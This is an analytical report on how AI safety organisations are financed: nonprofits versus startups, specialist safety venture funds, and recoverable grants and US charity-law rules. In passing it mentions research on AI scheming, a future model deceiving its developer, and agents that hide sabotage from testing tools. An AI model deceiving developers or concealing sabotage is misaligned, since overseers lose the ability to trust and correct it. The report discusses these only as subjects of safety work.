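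Conjecture started before ChatGPT existed, when there were few AI agents to monitor. Its early product, a transcription tool called Verbalize, had little to do with alignment and was mainly a way to earn money. A company like this has to succeed at an ordinary business before it can pay for any safety research, and it learns nothing about alignment from its customers. In 2023, Conjecture turned from a mix of research projects to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI that reasons in steps people can follow. The founders wrote the new plan, and outsiders can't tell how much the need for products influenced it.

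Conjecture also shared a funding risk with AI safety nonprofits, because one of its investors, Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to the field. When his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, a startup and a nonprofit that both relied on him would have been in trouble at the same time.

Some of Conjecture's work continued after the company abandoned its original plan. In December 2022, a Conjecture team that included Sharkey published early results on sparse autoencoders, the method Goodfire later sold through Ember. Sharkey later co-founded Apollo with grant money, then joined Goodfire. Venture capital funded his research first, then grants, then venture capital again, so it would be hard to credit the results to either source.

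Elicit makes a tool that finds and summarises scientific papers. It grew out of Ought, a nonprofit that studied how AI could help people reason through difficult questions. Manifund groups it with Apollo as an organisation that left a nonprofit in order to grow. The tool was already Ought's main product before the company existed, so investors can't have caused the move from research to software. They may have influenced the company's later work, since far more people want help reading papers than want to study how to supervise AI.

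Manifund may be right that tools for thinking and research do good beyond helping their customers. But Elicit can help someone make AI more capable just as easily as it can help a safety researcher, so a donor would find it much harder to estimate Elicit's effect on safety than Apollo's or Goodfire's, even with perfect information about its sales.

### Resolution and the argument from size

Apollo and Elicit both gave growth as a reason for becoming companies. Manifund argues that a for-profit can grow much more easily than a nonprofit, and that Google would never have accomplished as much if it had been a nonprofit. Some people assume that a safety organisation can become large only as a company.

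Resolution is good evidence against the stronger claim. Researchers from Timaeus and the alignment team at UK AISI launched it in June 2026, initially as Sequent, a name the London code-verification startup also uses. A month later it announced $160 million from Coefficient Giving, more than Goodfire raised in its Series B. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), this was about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit.

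Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is a base amount and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Large grants used to be rare, which may explain why nonprofits looked so small. Coefficient Giving says it made most of its $20 million-plus grants for global catastrophic risks in 2026. FAR.AI had already shown in 2025 that a nonprofit lab could raise more than $30 million from several funders.

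Resolution's plan would have been hard to sell to a venture firm. Resolution aims to give people principled reasons, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, to expect the system to be safe. One approach is to prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level as training time and data increase. Resolution doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but hopes to bring actual training closer to the conditions under which the proofs hold. Timaeus adds singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics it uses to study how a network's abilities form during training.

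Resolution plans to publish its results by default, after checking whether they could help someone do harm. It also stayed independent of the AI companies so that its staff could "yell" if they found only obstacles to alignment. If the work succeeds, it will be hard to sell because every developer can use it for free, and a warning that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system would be even harder to sell.

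Geoffrey Irving and the other founders chose a large organisation for reasons unrelated to profit. They expect developers to share unreleased models only with outsiders who have strong security, which is expensive for a small group. They also want researchers in different areas to exchange ideas constantly, because groups that compare notes every six months would do so only a few times before superintelligence arrives. Several research directors will have their own teams and considerable freedom, so that the organisation doesn't settle on one approach.

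Resolution is still a weaker example of growth than the grant suggests. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, but much of its founding team came from existing groups. Timaeus, for example, made the organisation larger by joining it but did not enlarge the field. Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its recruiting may worsen the shortage.

Resolution also depends on one funder. It may eventually want at least $1–1.5 billion, ten times the $100–150 million it originally sought. Coefficient expected to commit just over $1 billion to all its AI safety, security and fieldbuilding work in 2026, so it could hardly pay for this alone. Resolution hopes to attract other donors, including some of the new wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company with a popular product could reach that size without anyone's permission. Its shares would also help it hire, whereas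 Resolution pays well above the usual nonprofit rates but can't match the equity that the leading AI companies offer.

Goodfire hasn't shown that it can grow by selling to customers either. It raised $207 million in three rounds, but hasn't published enough about its revenue to show how much of its growth came from sales. So far, Goodfire and Resolution have both grown mainly by persuading a few people with a lot of money that their research matters. Goodfire has the advantage of several investors, so it would probably survive if one of them changed its mind.

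In 2023, Apollo based its choice partly on how much philanthropic money was available, and the same donors can now offer much more. If it were choosing today, it might be able to get a very large grant for its research on scheming, but it would probably still want investors for Watcher. A founder with no product to sell now has less reason to invent one just to grow.

### What would show that investors changed an agenda

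Four companies can show that something is possible. Apollo and Goodfire show that investors will sometimes tolerate, or even want, research that nobody has to pay for. They don't show how often this happens. Suppose a fraction *p* of venture-funded safety companies stop publishing such research soon after they take investment. The chance that *n* companies picked at random would all continue is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

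Even if 77% of safety companies stopped publishing, the chance that two chosen at random had both continued would still be above 5%, so finding two that had wouldn't be very surprising. If twenty companies had all kept publishing, the same 5% threshold would limit the share that stop to about 14%.

The true uncertainty is larger because Apollo and Goodfire are not a random sample. Both had well-known founders and more offers of money than most startups get, which makes it easier to refuse an investor's demands. A company that gave up on alignment to sell ordinary software may no longer call itself a safety company, so a current list of safety companies would omit it.

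Apollo announced its investors less than a year ago. Seed money commonly lasts 18 months to two years, and a company with cash can ignore a good deal of pressure. Apollo will face more pressure when it needs another round and new investors ask how fast Watcher's sales are growing.

Better evidence would compare companies with similar nonprofits over the same period. Suppose that before funding, both kinds of organisation have 80% of their staff on research that no customer would buy. Two years later, the figure is 40% at the companies and 65% at the nonprofits. Some of the companies' 40-point fall would have happened anyway, because researchers everywhere were becoming more practical. Subtracting the nonprofits' 15-point fall leaves 25 percentage points.

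Investors might not have caused even those 25 points, since founders who already want to build products are more likely to look for investors. It would be fairer to compare teams that applied for both kinds of money and got one or the other largely by luck, but there are probably too few of them to study yet. For now, Transluce is a useful comparison for Apollo. It's a nonprofit with a product for analysing agents, and it is also examining OpenAI's alignment tests from the inside. If Apollo dropped its research on scheming over the next two years while Transluce kept doing similar work, investors would be a plausible cause.

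The most direct evidence would come from inside a company, such as a board vote to close a research project over the founders' objections, or an investor's decision to make the next payment depend on sales. Former researchers could describe what happened, though those who left unhappy may blame investors for the founders' decisions. A plan written before the investment would help check their accounts.

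A donor who invests in the monitoring company could help create this record. Before taking the money, the three engineers could write down which rare failures they plan to study and how many people will work on them, and agree to report the staffing numbers every year. If those numbers fell, the donor could ask who made the decision and why.

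## How safety venture funds state their aims and choose companies

A donor who invests in a venture fund lets its managers choose the companies. The donor can still read how the managers define safety, how much they invest and what they refuse to fund, and then check this against the companies they have chosen. Most specialist safety funds are young and have only a few partners, so those partners' idea of safety has a large effect on which startups get early money.

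### The Safe AI Fund

Geoff Ralston was president of the startup programme Y Combinator from 2019 to 2022. He launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF) in 2025 with his own money, and it has since invested in nearly 30 companies, according to TIME's *Geoff Ralston* (2026). McKay's *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* gives the standard terms as $100,000 on a SAFE with a $10 million cap. *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)*, from the investor directory Superscout, describes the cap as post-money, which means the $10 million includes the money raised through SAFEs. SAIF therefore gets 1% of the company before the next round dilutes it, or more if the new investors value the company below the cap.

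If our three engineers paid themselves $150,000 a year each, SAIF's money would last less than three months. It is meant to get them to their next funding round. Ralston meets founders every week, coaches them on applying to Y Combinator and introduces them to other investors. This help comes early enough to affect whether a company starts, but a team that Y Combinator would have accepted anyway gains much less from it.

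Ralston wouldn't tell McKay how large the fund was or who else backed it. The newsletter Slidebean called it a $10 million fund, probably confusing the cap with the fund's size. If every company received the standard amount, SAIF's first investments would total just under $3 million. But some of the terms must have been different, because SAIF's holdings include Goodfire, which investors already valued at $200 million in April 2025.

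SAIF defines safety broadly. In *Accelerating Safely*, the fund's launch statement, Ralston says that "if it is related to AI safety and / or security, we're interested". His examples include tools for alignment and interpretability, better information security, early warning of new pathogens, superhuman forecasting, software that helps people spot disinformation, and tools for negotiating trade deals and treaties. He adds that SAIF is flexible about a company's field but "very selective on people and ideas".

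The portfolio is about as broad as the statement. Ralston describes three of the companies in *How profits can drive AI safety*. Lucid Computing uses cryptography to show where in the world an AI model is running, the AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents, and Chimera Cybersecurity defends small businesses against attacks. Superscout also lists AgentHub, which simulates and evaluates agents; SureMark, which protects people against deepfakes; and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources. A donor who worries about AI escaping human control would probably want to fund Lucid and Goodfire, but might not count NewsGuard as AI safety.

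SAIF won't invest in fully autonomous weapons. According to Slidebean, it also won't invest in technology that could help someone make a biological weapon, unless the product is meant to stop such weapons. These rules are clear, but they exclude few of the companies likely to seek money from a safety fund. SAIF could also still invest in a weapon that chooses its own targets but waits for a person to approve the strike, because such a weapon isn't fully autonomous. A rule against products that make AI more capable would have excluded many more applicants, but it would have been much harder to apply.

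### Ralston's case for profitable safety

Ralston mainly argues that people adopt a dangerous technology widely only once they trust it. Billions of passengers board aeroplanes each year because decades of work have made flying safe. Online business depends on cybersecurity, which is now a $300 billion industry. Ralston expects AI to follow the same path, with plenty of customers for companies that make it trustworthy. He also thinks philanthropy and regulation alone can't bring safety to the necessary scale. He answers the question of whether safety companies can become lasting, profitable businesses by saying that they must.

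This is a good reason to want such businesses, but it doesn't show that they will succeed. His two examples support the argument less than they seem to. Governments license aircraft and investigate crashes, so airlines didn't make flying safe just because passengers would pay for it. Companies buy cybersecurity largely to protect themselves, and self-protection is a much weaker motive for preventing an AI catastrophe. The examples do show that a safety industry can grow very large when the law requires its products or the buyer bears the harm.

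Ralston, the fund's founder, concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to resolve some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI that threatens human existence, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, and a society that can no longer agree on what is real. He thinks these need public investment, international cooperation and sustained research. His view implies that investing in startups is unlikely to be enough for a donor who cares mainly about misaligned AI.

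He has acted on this. SAIF, like Halcyon Futures, was an original backer of the Alignment Project, the grant programme run by UK AISI. Ralston has also started a nonprofit to develop the Bio Action Plan, which calls for $2.5 billion of philanthropic money to defend against pandemics as AI makes biological engineering easier.

TIME reports that Ralston's team at SAIF became "a little less optimistic" that it was making a difference, and that the fund then began to focus more on catastrophic risks. This change was presumably easier to make because so much of the money was Ralston's. A manager who has promised outside investors a broad portfolio of security companies has less freedom to change the plan. But Ralston could use the same freedom to move the fund away from catastrophic risks.

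Ralston explained his choice of a fund by telling TIME that after 12 years at Y Combinator, "I kind of have a hammer." He wants safety startups to have product-market fit, meaning a product that enough customers want, according to the episode notes in Metacast's *Stop What Could Go Wrong and Build a Safer AI Future* (2025). He uses his weekly meetings partly to help founders find it. He therefore selects founders for their ideas about safety and then helps them adapt those ideas to the market.

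### Juniper Ventures and DNV

Juniper Ventures, in San Francisco, invests only in AI assurance. It raised its first fund in 2024, and its early investments included Goodfire and Haize Labs, according to the company directory Extruct AI. NFX's profile of Nick Fitz, one of Juniper's founders, lists his smallest investment as $100,000 and his usual investment as $500,000. SAIF's standard investment is also $100,000.

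Juniper's partners also mentor people at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS's *Juniper Ventures* sets out what they mean by assurance, layer by layer:

| Layer | What Juniper includes |
|---|---|
| Physical | Energy, hardware, networking |
| Cloud | Computing, security, audits |
| Model | Data, evaluations, interpretability |
| Running the model | Inference, guardrails, observability |
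| Distribution | Authentication, agents, integrations |
| Governance | Compliance, insurance, policy |

The monitoring company would fit easily under observability, which means letting operators see what a running system is doing. But almost any company that supplies the AI industry could fit somewhere in this table. A startup that provides electricity to data centres might make AI safer if it gave governments a reliable way to shut the centres down, but if it only provided cheaper electricity, it would mainly help developers train larger models. Juniper's list doesn't distinguish between these two cases, so its partners have to judge which one applies.

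The partners say they want founders who are "incredibly ambitious about technical AI safety". They value experience doing research or building products, but care more about judgement and independence. They also look for ideas that seem obvious to the founder but that nobody has built.

DNV reports that Juniper's second fund began with Apollo Research, Alien Labs and Workshop Labs. Alien Labs verifies the identities of people and AI agents. Workshop Labs develops private AI systems for people and organisations with sensitive data. Apollo's work on deception is close to the centre of AI safety by almost any definition. The other two companies address trust and privacy, which matter to many ordinary customers but are further from the worst risks.

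DNV put $2.5 million into this fund after working with Juniper for about six months. The investment is part of a wider DNV programme to back AI assurance. Kaare Helle, who runs DNV's venture arm, considers assurance essential for using AI safely in high-risk settings. As a certifier, DNV benefits if industrial companies adopt AI and pay somebody to check it.

DNV could affect which companies Juniper chooses, even without a vote on individual deals, because Juniper will probably want its money again for a third fund. A startup that helps factories or shipping companies pass an inspection would be more useful to DNV than one that tests whether a future model might deceive its developer. DNV also has less reason than a safety donor to want AI adopted slowly. But it may be more patient than a purely financial investor, because it learns about new technology even when returns are poor.

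The first three investments show no obvious sign of DNV's influence, because none of the companies mainly serves heavy industry. Juniper hasn't said how large its second fund is, so a donor can't tell how much the fund depends on DNV. DNV's contribution would be a quarter of a $10 million fund but 5% of a $50 million one.

DNV could also have a conflict of interest. It might certify a product that relies on software from a company in Juniper's fund, and it would profit indirectly if that software sold well. Disclosure would help, as it does for auditors with financial ties to the companies they audit.

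### Halcyon, Macroscopic, Lionheart and 50Y

Mike McCormick spent years in venture capital before starting Halcyon Futures as a nonprofit. In the interview *Mike McCormick*, Shaughnessy (2025) describes the model as "nonprofit first, fund second", and the two discuss why venture capital wasn't enough. The Network Search's *Mike Mccormick* dates the fund, Halcyon Ventures, to 2025.

A founder doesn't have to invent a product to get money from Halcyon. If the three engineers decided that their research on rare failures would never sell, Halcyon could give them a grant instead of buying shares, whereas an ordinary venture firm would turn them away. Halcyon's staff could discuss with the engineers which form suited the work, but would still have to decide, and might be tempted to invest in the most promising teams rather than give them grants, because investments can earn a return.

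The nonprofit can also pay people before they have an organisation, when a funder is most likely to make a difference. Shaughnessy's notes give Goodfire as an example of Halcyon's "career grants", which help people move into work such as interpretability research.

MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* gives an unusually detailed list of what Halcyon wants built. In AI safety, the list includes interpretability, the control of untrusted models, and ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. In biosecurity, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and disinfecting air with ultraviolet light. In cybersecurity, Halcyon limits itself to new kinds of AI attack and protecting critical infrastructure and the most advanced models. The list also includes AI consciousness and moral status, which would be very hard to turn into a business.

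McCormick has what Shaughnessy calls "conviction filters" for mission-driven founders. Halcyon also wants people who are open to changing their plans and to failing. These requirements can conflict, because a founder with strong convictions about safety may refuse to change a product that isn't selling, while one who changes plans easily may give up the safety work first. Halcyon presumably wants people who will keep the aim and change the method, but they are hard to recognise in advance.

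McCormick writes in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that he helped founders launch more than 20 organisations in two years, and later helped them raise over $300 million. Granted AI, a directory of grants, gives a later figure of $350 million for 20 organisations, an average of $17.5 million each. If that total includes Goodfire's $207 million, the other 19 raised an average of about $7.5 million. As with Timaeus, the later funding shows that Halcyon can find people whom other funders want to support, but not that AI became safer.

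Macroscopic also makes both grants and investments, but it focuses on different problems. According to the EA Forum, these are conflict between AI systems or their users, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. Its Idealist profile also lists animal welfare and a team of 14. Few of these problems have paying customers, so most of the work will need grants. But Macroscopic has bought shares in Anthropic, so its priorities don't rule out investing in companies, even those that build frontier models.

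Lionheart Ventures is a more conventional venture firm. It invests in AI and new mental health technology, backs "exceptional, ethical founders" and aims to earn attractive returns, according to *Lionheart Ventures*, a page from St Anne's College, Oxford, where the firm's founder, David Langer, studied. Longterm Wiki's *Lionheart Ventures Portfolio* lists the firm's holdings, which include Anthropic and Causative Labs, a company that works on steering AI towards human benefit.

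Lionheart says its purpose is to reduce risks to civilisation, and AI Ecosystem's *Lionheart Ventures Investors* supports this by giving a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100. The number resembles a well-known estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, but his covers any existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, including a collapse that people survive but never recover from. Mental health companies may do a lot of good without much changing the risk of such a catastrophe. If they made up half of Lionheart's portfolio, a donor who cared only about AI safety would have to assume that half of the money did nothing for it.

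50Y, which led Apollo's seed round, backs young companies that use science and engineering to solve large social problems. It doesn't specialize in safety, so safety startups compete for its money with companies in fields such as climate and medicine. This makes 50Y a useful partner for a safety donor, because the money it put into Apollo would otherwise probably have gone to another field.

### Accelerators and angel networks

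An accelerator takes in a group of startups for a few months, usually invests a small sum in each, and helps them find customers and investors. Seldon Labs runs one in San Francisco for AI security and assurance. Its first group included Andon Labs, Lucid Computing and Workshop Labs, and Seldon says the teams in it went on to raise more than $10 million in total. According to a listing by Effective Altruism, its second programme offered up to $500,000 each to between five and ten teams, and the areas it wanted included formal verification, control of computing power, interpretability and AI insurance.

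In its funding appeal on Manifund, Seldon is more open about what could go wrong than most funds are when they describe themselves. It warns that some of its companies may drift away from the most important safety problems, despite its advice on strategy and governance. The remaining teams would still build useful security tools, but the programme would do less good for its size.

On the same page, Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked Seldon what difference its first programme had made. Esben Kran, one of its founders, replied that the companies had received at least $565,000 of direct investment that they would not have received without Seldon. That is less than 6% of the $10 million they raised. The estimate is modest enough to be believable, and it shows that crediting an accelerator with all the money its graduates raise would greatly overstate its effect.

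Kran also said that Seldon had blocked a predatory investor who might have had a 40% chance of destroying one company's mission within two years. If so, this could be worth more than the $565,000, but outsiders can't check the 40% figure. He said Seldon had also helped companies become PBCs and supported changes to more viable business models. A more viable business can pay for more safety work, but it can also displace that work. Kran thinks Seldon does far more good than an equivalent nonprofit accelerator would, because its companies can grow so large. He admits, however, that the founders' strong opinions limited Seldon's influence on their strategy.

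Catalyze Impact runs an incubator in London for new safety organisations and accepts both for-profit and nonprofit founders. It reports that eleven organisations took part in its winter 2024/25 programme and that several got their first money through its Seed Funding Network. Networks like this introduce new teams to individual funders, including angels, who invest their own money in young companies. A donor with $1 million who joined one would see teams before they had approached a venture firm, but would have to judge them without a fund manager's help.

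### The stated tests side by side

| Organisation | What fits | What it asks of founders | Size of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | Anything related to AI safety or security, with more focus lately on catastrophic risks | Exceptional people and ideas, and a product customers want | $100,000 as standard |
| Juniper | AI assurance at every layer | Ambition about technical safety, judgement, independence | Usually about $500,000 |
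| Halcyon | AI safety, biosecurity, critical cybersecurity | Conviction, technical skill, willingness to change plans | Up to $5 million, sometimes more |
| Macroscopic | Conflict, malevolent actors, AI and animal welfare | No test stated | Up to $100 million a year across all grants and investments |
| Lionheart | AI and mental health technology | Exceptional and ethical | Not stated |
| Seldon | AI security, assurance and related infrastructure | Technical strength and a commitment to safety | Up to $500,000 |

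Most of these tests concern the founder's character as much as the product. This is reasonable when a company is new and its product will probably change. But founders can learn from a fund's website what its partners hope to hear, and they can easily sound committed in an interview even if they are not.

Suppose 30 of 100 applicants would turn down a large contract that harmed safety. An interviewer recognises 80% of them, but wrongly believes 40% of the other 70 would too. The fund then accepts 24 committed founders and 28 uncommitted ones, so only 46% of its founders would turn down the contract. If the interviewer were wrong about just 10% of the uncommitted applicants, the fund would accept only 7 of them, and the share would rise to 77%.

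A fund can therefore learn more from actions that an uncommitted founder probably wouldn't have taken, such as leaving a well-paid job, publishing research that helped competitors, or refusing a customer. The fund still can't predict from these actions what the founders will do when they have forty employees to pay.

### Three hard cases

Chimera and Asymmetric Security are both cybersecurity companies with money from safety investors. Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures* reports that Asymmetric raised $4.2 million in January 2026 from a group that included Ralston and Halcyon Ventures. Tech.eu lists the company simply under cybersecurity. Almost any cybersecurity company passes SAIF's original test. Halcyon's test is stricter because the company has to deal with new AI attacks or protect something critical. A product that defends small shops against fraud would probably fail it, while one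 that prevents theft of the most advanced models would pass easily.

AI makes cyberattacks cheaper, so funding ordinary cybersecurity can reduce one of AI's harms, but many other investors already fund it. Ralston's $300 billion figure shows that safety can be profitable, but it also suggests that a good security company will raise money without a safety fund. A donor's money will probably add little here, unless the company protects something that the usual customers don't pay to protect.

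Identity checking is harder to judge. Alien Labs fits Juniper's list, which includes authentication, and SAIF has also invested in identity companies. If AI agents had reliable identities, investigators could trace a harmful action to the agent responsible and the business running it. People could also tell whether they were dealing with a machine. But most paying customers probably want to stop fraud.

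The same technology could help a government follow everybody who uses the internet. Ralston lists surveillance that locks in authoritarian rule among the gravest dangers, and Macroscopic worries about what malevolent leaders could do with AI. So a donor needs to know how the product works as well as what it is for. A system that proves somebody is human without revealing who they are is much safer than one that stores everyone's identity in a central database, but none of the tests in the table distinguishes between the two.

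The most difficult case is a tool that both makes AI safer and speeds up its development. AgentHub's simulations could reveal dangerous behaviour before a business uses an agent, but they could also help developers build more capable agents faster. Ralston would probably not see this as a problem, since he argues that safety leads to wider adoption. But wider adoption also creates more chances for something to go wrong.

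Suppose a business's agents make 100 serious errors a year, and a testing tool prevents 20% of them. If the business then trusts its agents enough to use 30% more of them, the number of errors becomes 100 × 1.3 × 0.8 = 104, more than before. If the tool prevented half of the errors instead, there would be 65. Flying became safer overall because accident rates fell much faster than traffic grew, and the same could happen with AI agents.

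The calculation looks worse for failures the tool can't detect. If testing catches everyday mistakes but misses an agent that hides sabotage, the business still runs 30% more agents, and the risk of sabotage rises by about 30%. This company would pass any test based on whether its product is "related to safety". A donor would have to ask the fund's managers whether they estimate how much a product will speed up AI development, and whether they have ever rejected a company for that reason.

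### Shared holdings

Many of the same companies appear in several portfolios.

| Company | Safety investors and accelerators |
|---|---|
| Goodfire | SAIF, Juniper, Halcyon |
| Lucid Computing | SAIF, Halcyon, Seldon |
| Archia | SAIF, Halcyon |
| Haize Labs | Juniper, Halcyon |
| Andon Labs | Halcyon, Seldon |
| Workshop Labs | Juniper, Seldon |
| Apollo Research | Juniper, Macroscopic |
| Anthropic | Macroscopic, Lionheart |

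Some of these entries come from directories, which contain mistakes. For example, Granted AI lists Transluce in the portfolio of Halcyon's venture fund, but Transluce is a nonprofit, so any support must have been a grant. The overlap is still too large to be the result of such mistakes. A donor who divided $1 million among SAIF, Juniper and Halcyon would own parts of many of the same companies and pay more than one set of managers to choose them.

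Juniper and Seldon also share people. Kran is a founder of Seldon and a partner at Juniper, and Juniper's Nick Fitz advises Seldon. When Juniper invested in Workshop Labs after Seldon's programme, it had the advantage of knowing the company well. But the investment doesn't give donors an independent judgement of Seldon's choice.

Overlap also affects founders whom no fund chooses. Suppose four funds each accept one applicant in ten. If they judged independently, a founder who applied to all four would have a 34% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). If they always agreed, the chance would be 10%. The real figure is somewhere in between, and the closer it is to 10%, the more a donor can add by looking at teams the funds have turned down.

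### What the funds don't publish

None of these funds has published its returns. For SAIF, Juniper and Halcyon Ventures, this is mostly because they are too young to have returns worth reporting. Their early figures would mainly reflect the prices later investors paid for a few companies such as Goodfire. Lionheart has been investing since 2019, so its results would be more useful to a donor.

The funds don't publish measures of impact either. They report companies funded, follow-on money and sometimes customers, but not incidents prevented or research that wouldn't otherwise exist. Estimates of impact would be rough, as those for Mind Ease were, but a manager who wrote one down before each investment could compare it with the results three years later, and investors could see whether the manager was learning from them.

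Rejections would be even more useful. A portfolio shows which companies passed both the safety test and the financial one, but not whether the safety test changed the fund's choices. A donor could ask a manager, in confidence, for the last ten companies the fund turned down and the main reason for each. If all ten had small markets or weak teams, the fund is probably choosing much as an ordinary venture firm would. A manager who had turned down a company because its product would have made AI more dangerous, even though the company was likely to make money, could show that the fund sometimes gives up likely profit for safety.

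## Financing between a grant and a share purchase

Besides giving the money away or buying shares, the donor with $1 million can provide money that a company repays with no profit to the donor, or money that becomes shares only if the company does well. These arrangements differ in what the donor gets back and, in the United States, in whether the payment counts as charitable.

### What comes back to the donor

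Suppose the three engineers have registered a company and want $200,000 to study rare failures. If they get a non-dilutive grant, they spend it on the study and repay nothing.

With a recoverable grant, they would repay the $200,000 later. *Social Impact Financing Playbook* (Mercer, 2025), a guide for development charities, describes an agreement in which an organisation meets certain conditions, receives the money and repays it on a fixed schedule, without interest or collateral. The funder can waive repayment in extraordinary circumstances, because it doesn't want to bankrupt the organisation. Mercer distinguishes this from a returnable grant, which the recipient has only a moral duty to repay.

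A revenue-share loan gives the lender a fixed percentage of sales until the payments reach a cap. With a 5% share and a $300,000 cap, a company with sales of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million in three successive years would pay $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000, and then owe nothing more. It would pay very little in a year with low sales, which suits a startup better than fixed instalments.

Much like a SAFE, a convertible grant becomes shares if the company later raises money from investors. The table shows what the donor would get back under each arrangement, using the same cap and dilution as the SAFE example.

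| Arrangement for $200,000 | Company fails before any sales | Company sells steadily, with no new investors or exit | Larger firm buys it for $100 million after one more round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dilutive grant | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Recoverable grant | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Revenue-share loan | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Convertible grant | $0 | $0 | $1.6 million |

If the company fails early, the donor loses everything in all four cases. The recoverable grant does best when the company is likely to have some income but unlikely to become very valuable. If the donor estimates a 60% chance of repayment after three years and discounts later money at 15% a year, R is 0.6/1.15³, or 0.39. That is about half the 0.75 in the earlier startup example, but the donor can use the money four years sooner. Repayment also reduces the safety work the company can do, because it could have spent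 the $200,000 on another engineer.

Mercer suggests a loan whose interest rate falls as the borrower achieves independently verified results. A safety donor could lend to a company that makes monitoring software and lower the rate each time the software caught a model that researchers had trained to hide sabotage. The company's engineers would then have a financial reason to work on failures that customers had not yet noticed.

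### When American law treats the money as charitable

A donor who funds a company with their own money can agree to any of these terms, but can't deduct the payment as a charitable gift. Foundations and donor-advised funds hold money that has already received a tax advantage, so the law restricts how they can use it.

A foundation that makes a grant to a company must exercise "expenditure responsibility". According to Stanford Law School's *For-Profit Grant Funding Guidance* (2025), this means investigating the company first and making sure it spends the money only on a charitable purpose. The company has to keep the grant separate from its other money, record staff hours on the project, and return whatever it doesn't use. Foundations therefore seldom pay a company's general running costs. Our engineers might get a grant to study rare failures, but not to fund a sales team.

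A foundation can also buy shares or lend money through a program-related investment (PRI). The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires the main purpose to be charitable. Making money can't be a significant purpose, and influencing legislation or elections can't be a purpose at all. To judge whether making money is a significant purpose, the IRS considers whether investors seeking only profit would probably have accepted the same terms.

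That is close to the test for additionality. A foundation would have had trouble presenting an investment in Goodfire's $150 million round as a PRI, because ordinary investors were eager to buy on the same terms. It would have a better case with a team that several venture firms had turned down.

The IRS's *Examples of Program-Related Investments* (2016) describes a recycling company in a developing country. A few investors who care about the environment have bought shares, but the company can't raise the rest of the money it needs because the expected return is too low for the risk. A foundation can buy shares on the same terms as those investors, even though it could make a lot of money if the company succeeds. By analogy, a foundation might be able to join a safety startup's round on equal terms if safety-minded investors were the only ones willing to take part.

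Another IRS example could apply to a company that has both a product and research nobody will buy. In the example, a drug company won't develop a vaccine for a disease that mainly affects poor people, so a foundation buys shares in a subsidiary set up to develop it. The subsidiary must publish its results and sell the vaccine to poor people at a price they can afford, but it can charge others the market price. The monitoring company could set up a similar subsidiary to study rare failures. But the IRS has no example about AI safety, so the foundation would need legal advice on whether the research counted as charitable.

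Program-related investments (PRIs) count towards the 5% of assets that American foundations must pay out each year, so a foundation can make them in place of grants. They are still rare. Stanford Law School cites a survey of 1,136 foundations in which PRIs made up $12 million, or 1.2%, of the $984 million the foundations gave away in 2024.

Loans have to pass the same test. None of the nine examples that the IRS added in 2016 is a revenue-share loan, but the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201821005* (2018) approved fairly similar loans as PRIs. A foundation wanted to lend to nonprofits and companies that serve disadvantaged children, sometimes without interest, and in some cases to accept partial repayment or none. Other foundations can't rely on a ruling issued to this one, and a lender that hopes to get back one and a half times its money would find it harder to show that income wasn't a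 significant purpose.

If a donor-advised fund makes a payment to a company, the charity that runs the fund owes a 20% tax unless the payment has a charitable purpose and the charity exercises expenditure responsibility (U.S. Code, *Donor Advised Funds*, 2023). On a $200,000 payment, the tax would be $40,000. Buying shares as an investment for the fund generally doesn't count as such a payment, because the charity still owns something of value.

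A grant can also trigger a tax if the donor who recommends it already holds shares in the company. If the donor gets more than an incidental benefit from the grant, the tax is 125% of the benefit. For example, if the donor personally owns 8% of the monitoring company and a $200,000 grant raises its value by $200,000, the donor's shares gain $16,000 and the tax would be $20,000.

### How Jaan Tallinn's money reaches companies

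The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants but doesn't pay them. When it recommends money for a company, a separate public benefit corporation, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), makes the payment. SFC's main client is Tallinn. Most of SFF's quick speculation grants to charities come from a donor-advised fund, but those to companies can go through SFC. This presumably means SFF doesn't have to supervise every company as a donor-advised fund would.

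A company must be incorporated and have a bank account before it applies. SFF can recommend only companies in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. It may make exceptions, but would then probably require a stricter commitment to open-source development, or other restrictions, to meet the standards of American charity law. Nonprofits in most countries can apply. They usually get their money within about 20 business days, although checks at the donor-advised fund can add one to three months. Background checks on a company can take just as long, which is a serious delay for a startup with three months of cash.

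In SFC's sample letter, *Grant Funding Award*, the company agrees to use the money only for a stated purpose and to send any reports SFC asks for. It also agrees to cover any legal claims against Tallinn or SFC that arise from its business. It gives up no shares or board seat and has nothing to repay.

By default, the Survival and Flourishing Fund requires grantees to release all intellectual property resulting from the grant under open licences. It makes exceptions where openness would defeat the purpose, as with parts that reveal whether someone has tampered with a device. Our engineers could accept open licensing for a study of rare failures, but they would probably refuse it for the monitoring software, because customers could then use the software without paying.

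Companies get only a small part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists four recipients that are clearly companies: the reproductive technology company Ovelle Bio ($667,000), Ulyssean ($186,000), Augur ($160,000) and the accelerator Seldon Labs ($53,000). Together they account for $1.07 million, or about 3% of the total, though some of the other recipients may be companies too.

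### What the donor gives up by taking no shares

A donor who takes no shares gets no financial return, no vote and no right to the information shareholders receive. But the donor avoids negotiating a valuation and has no financial reason to favour the company over its rivals. The founders also keep more of the company, so they have more shares to offer employees and later investors.

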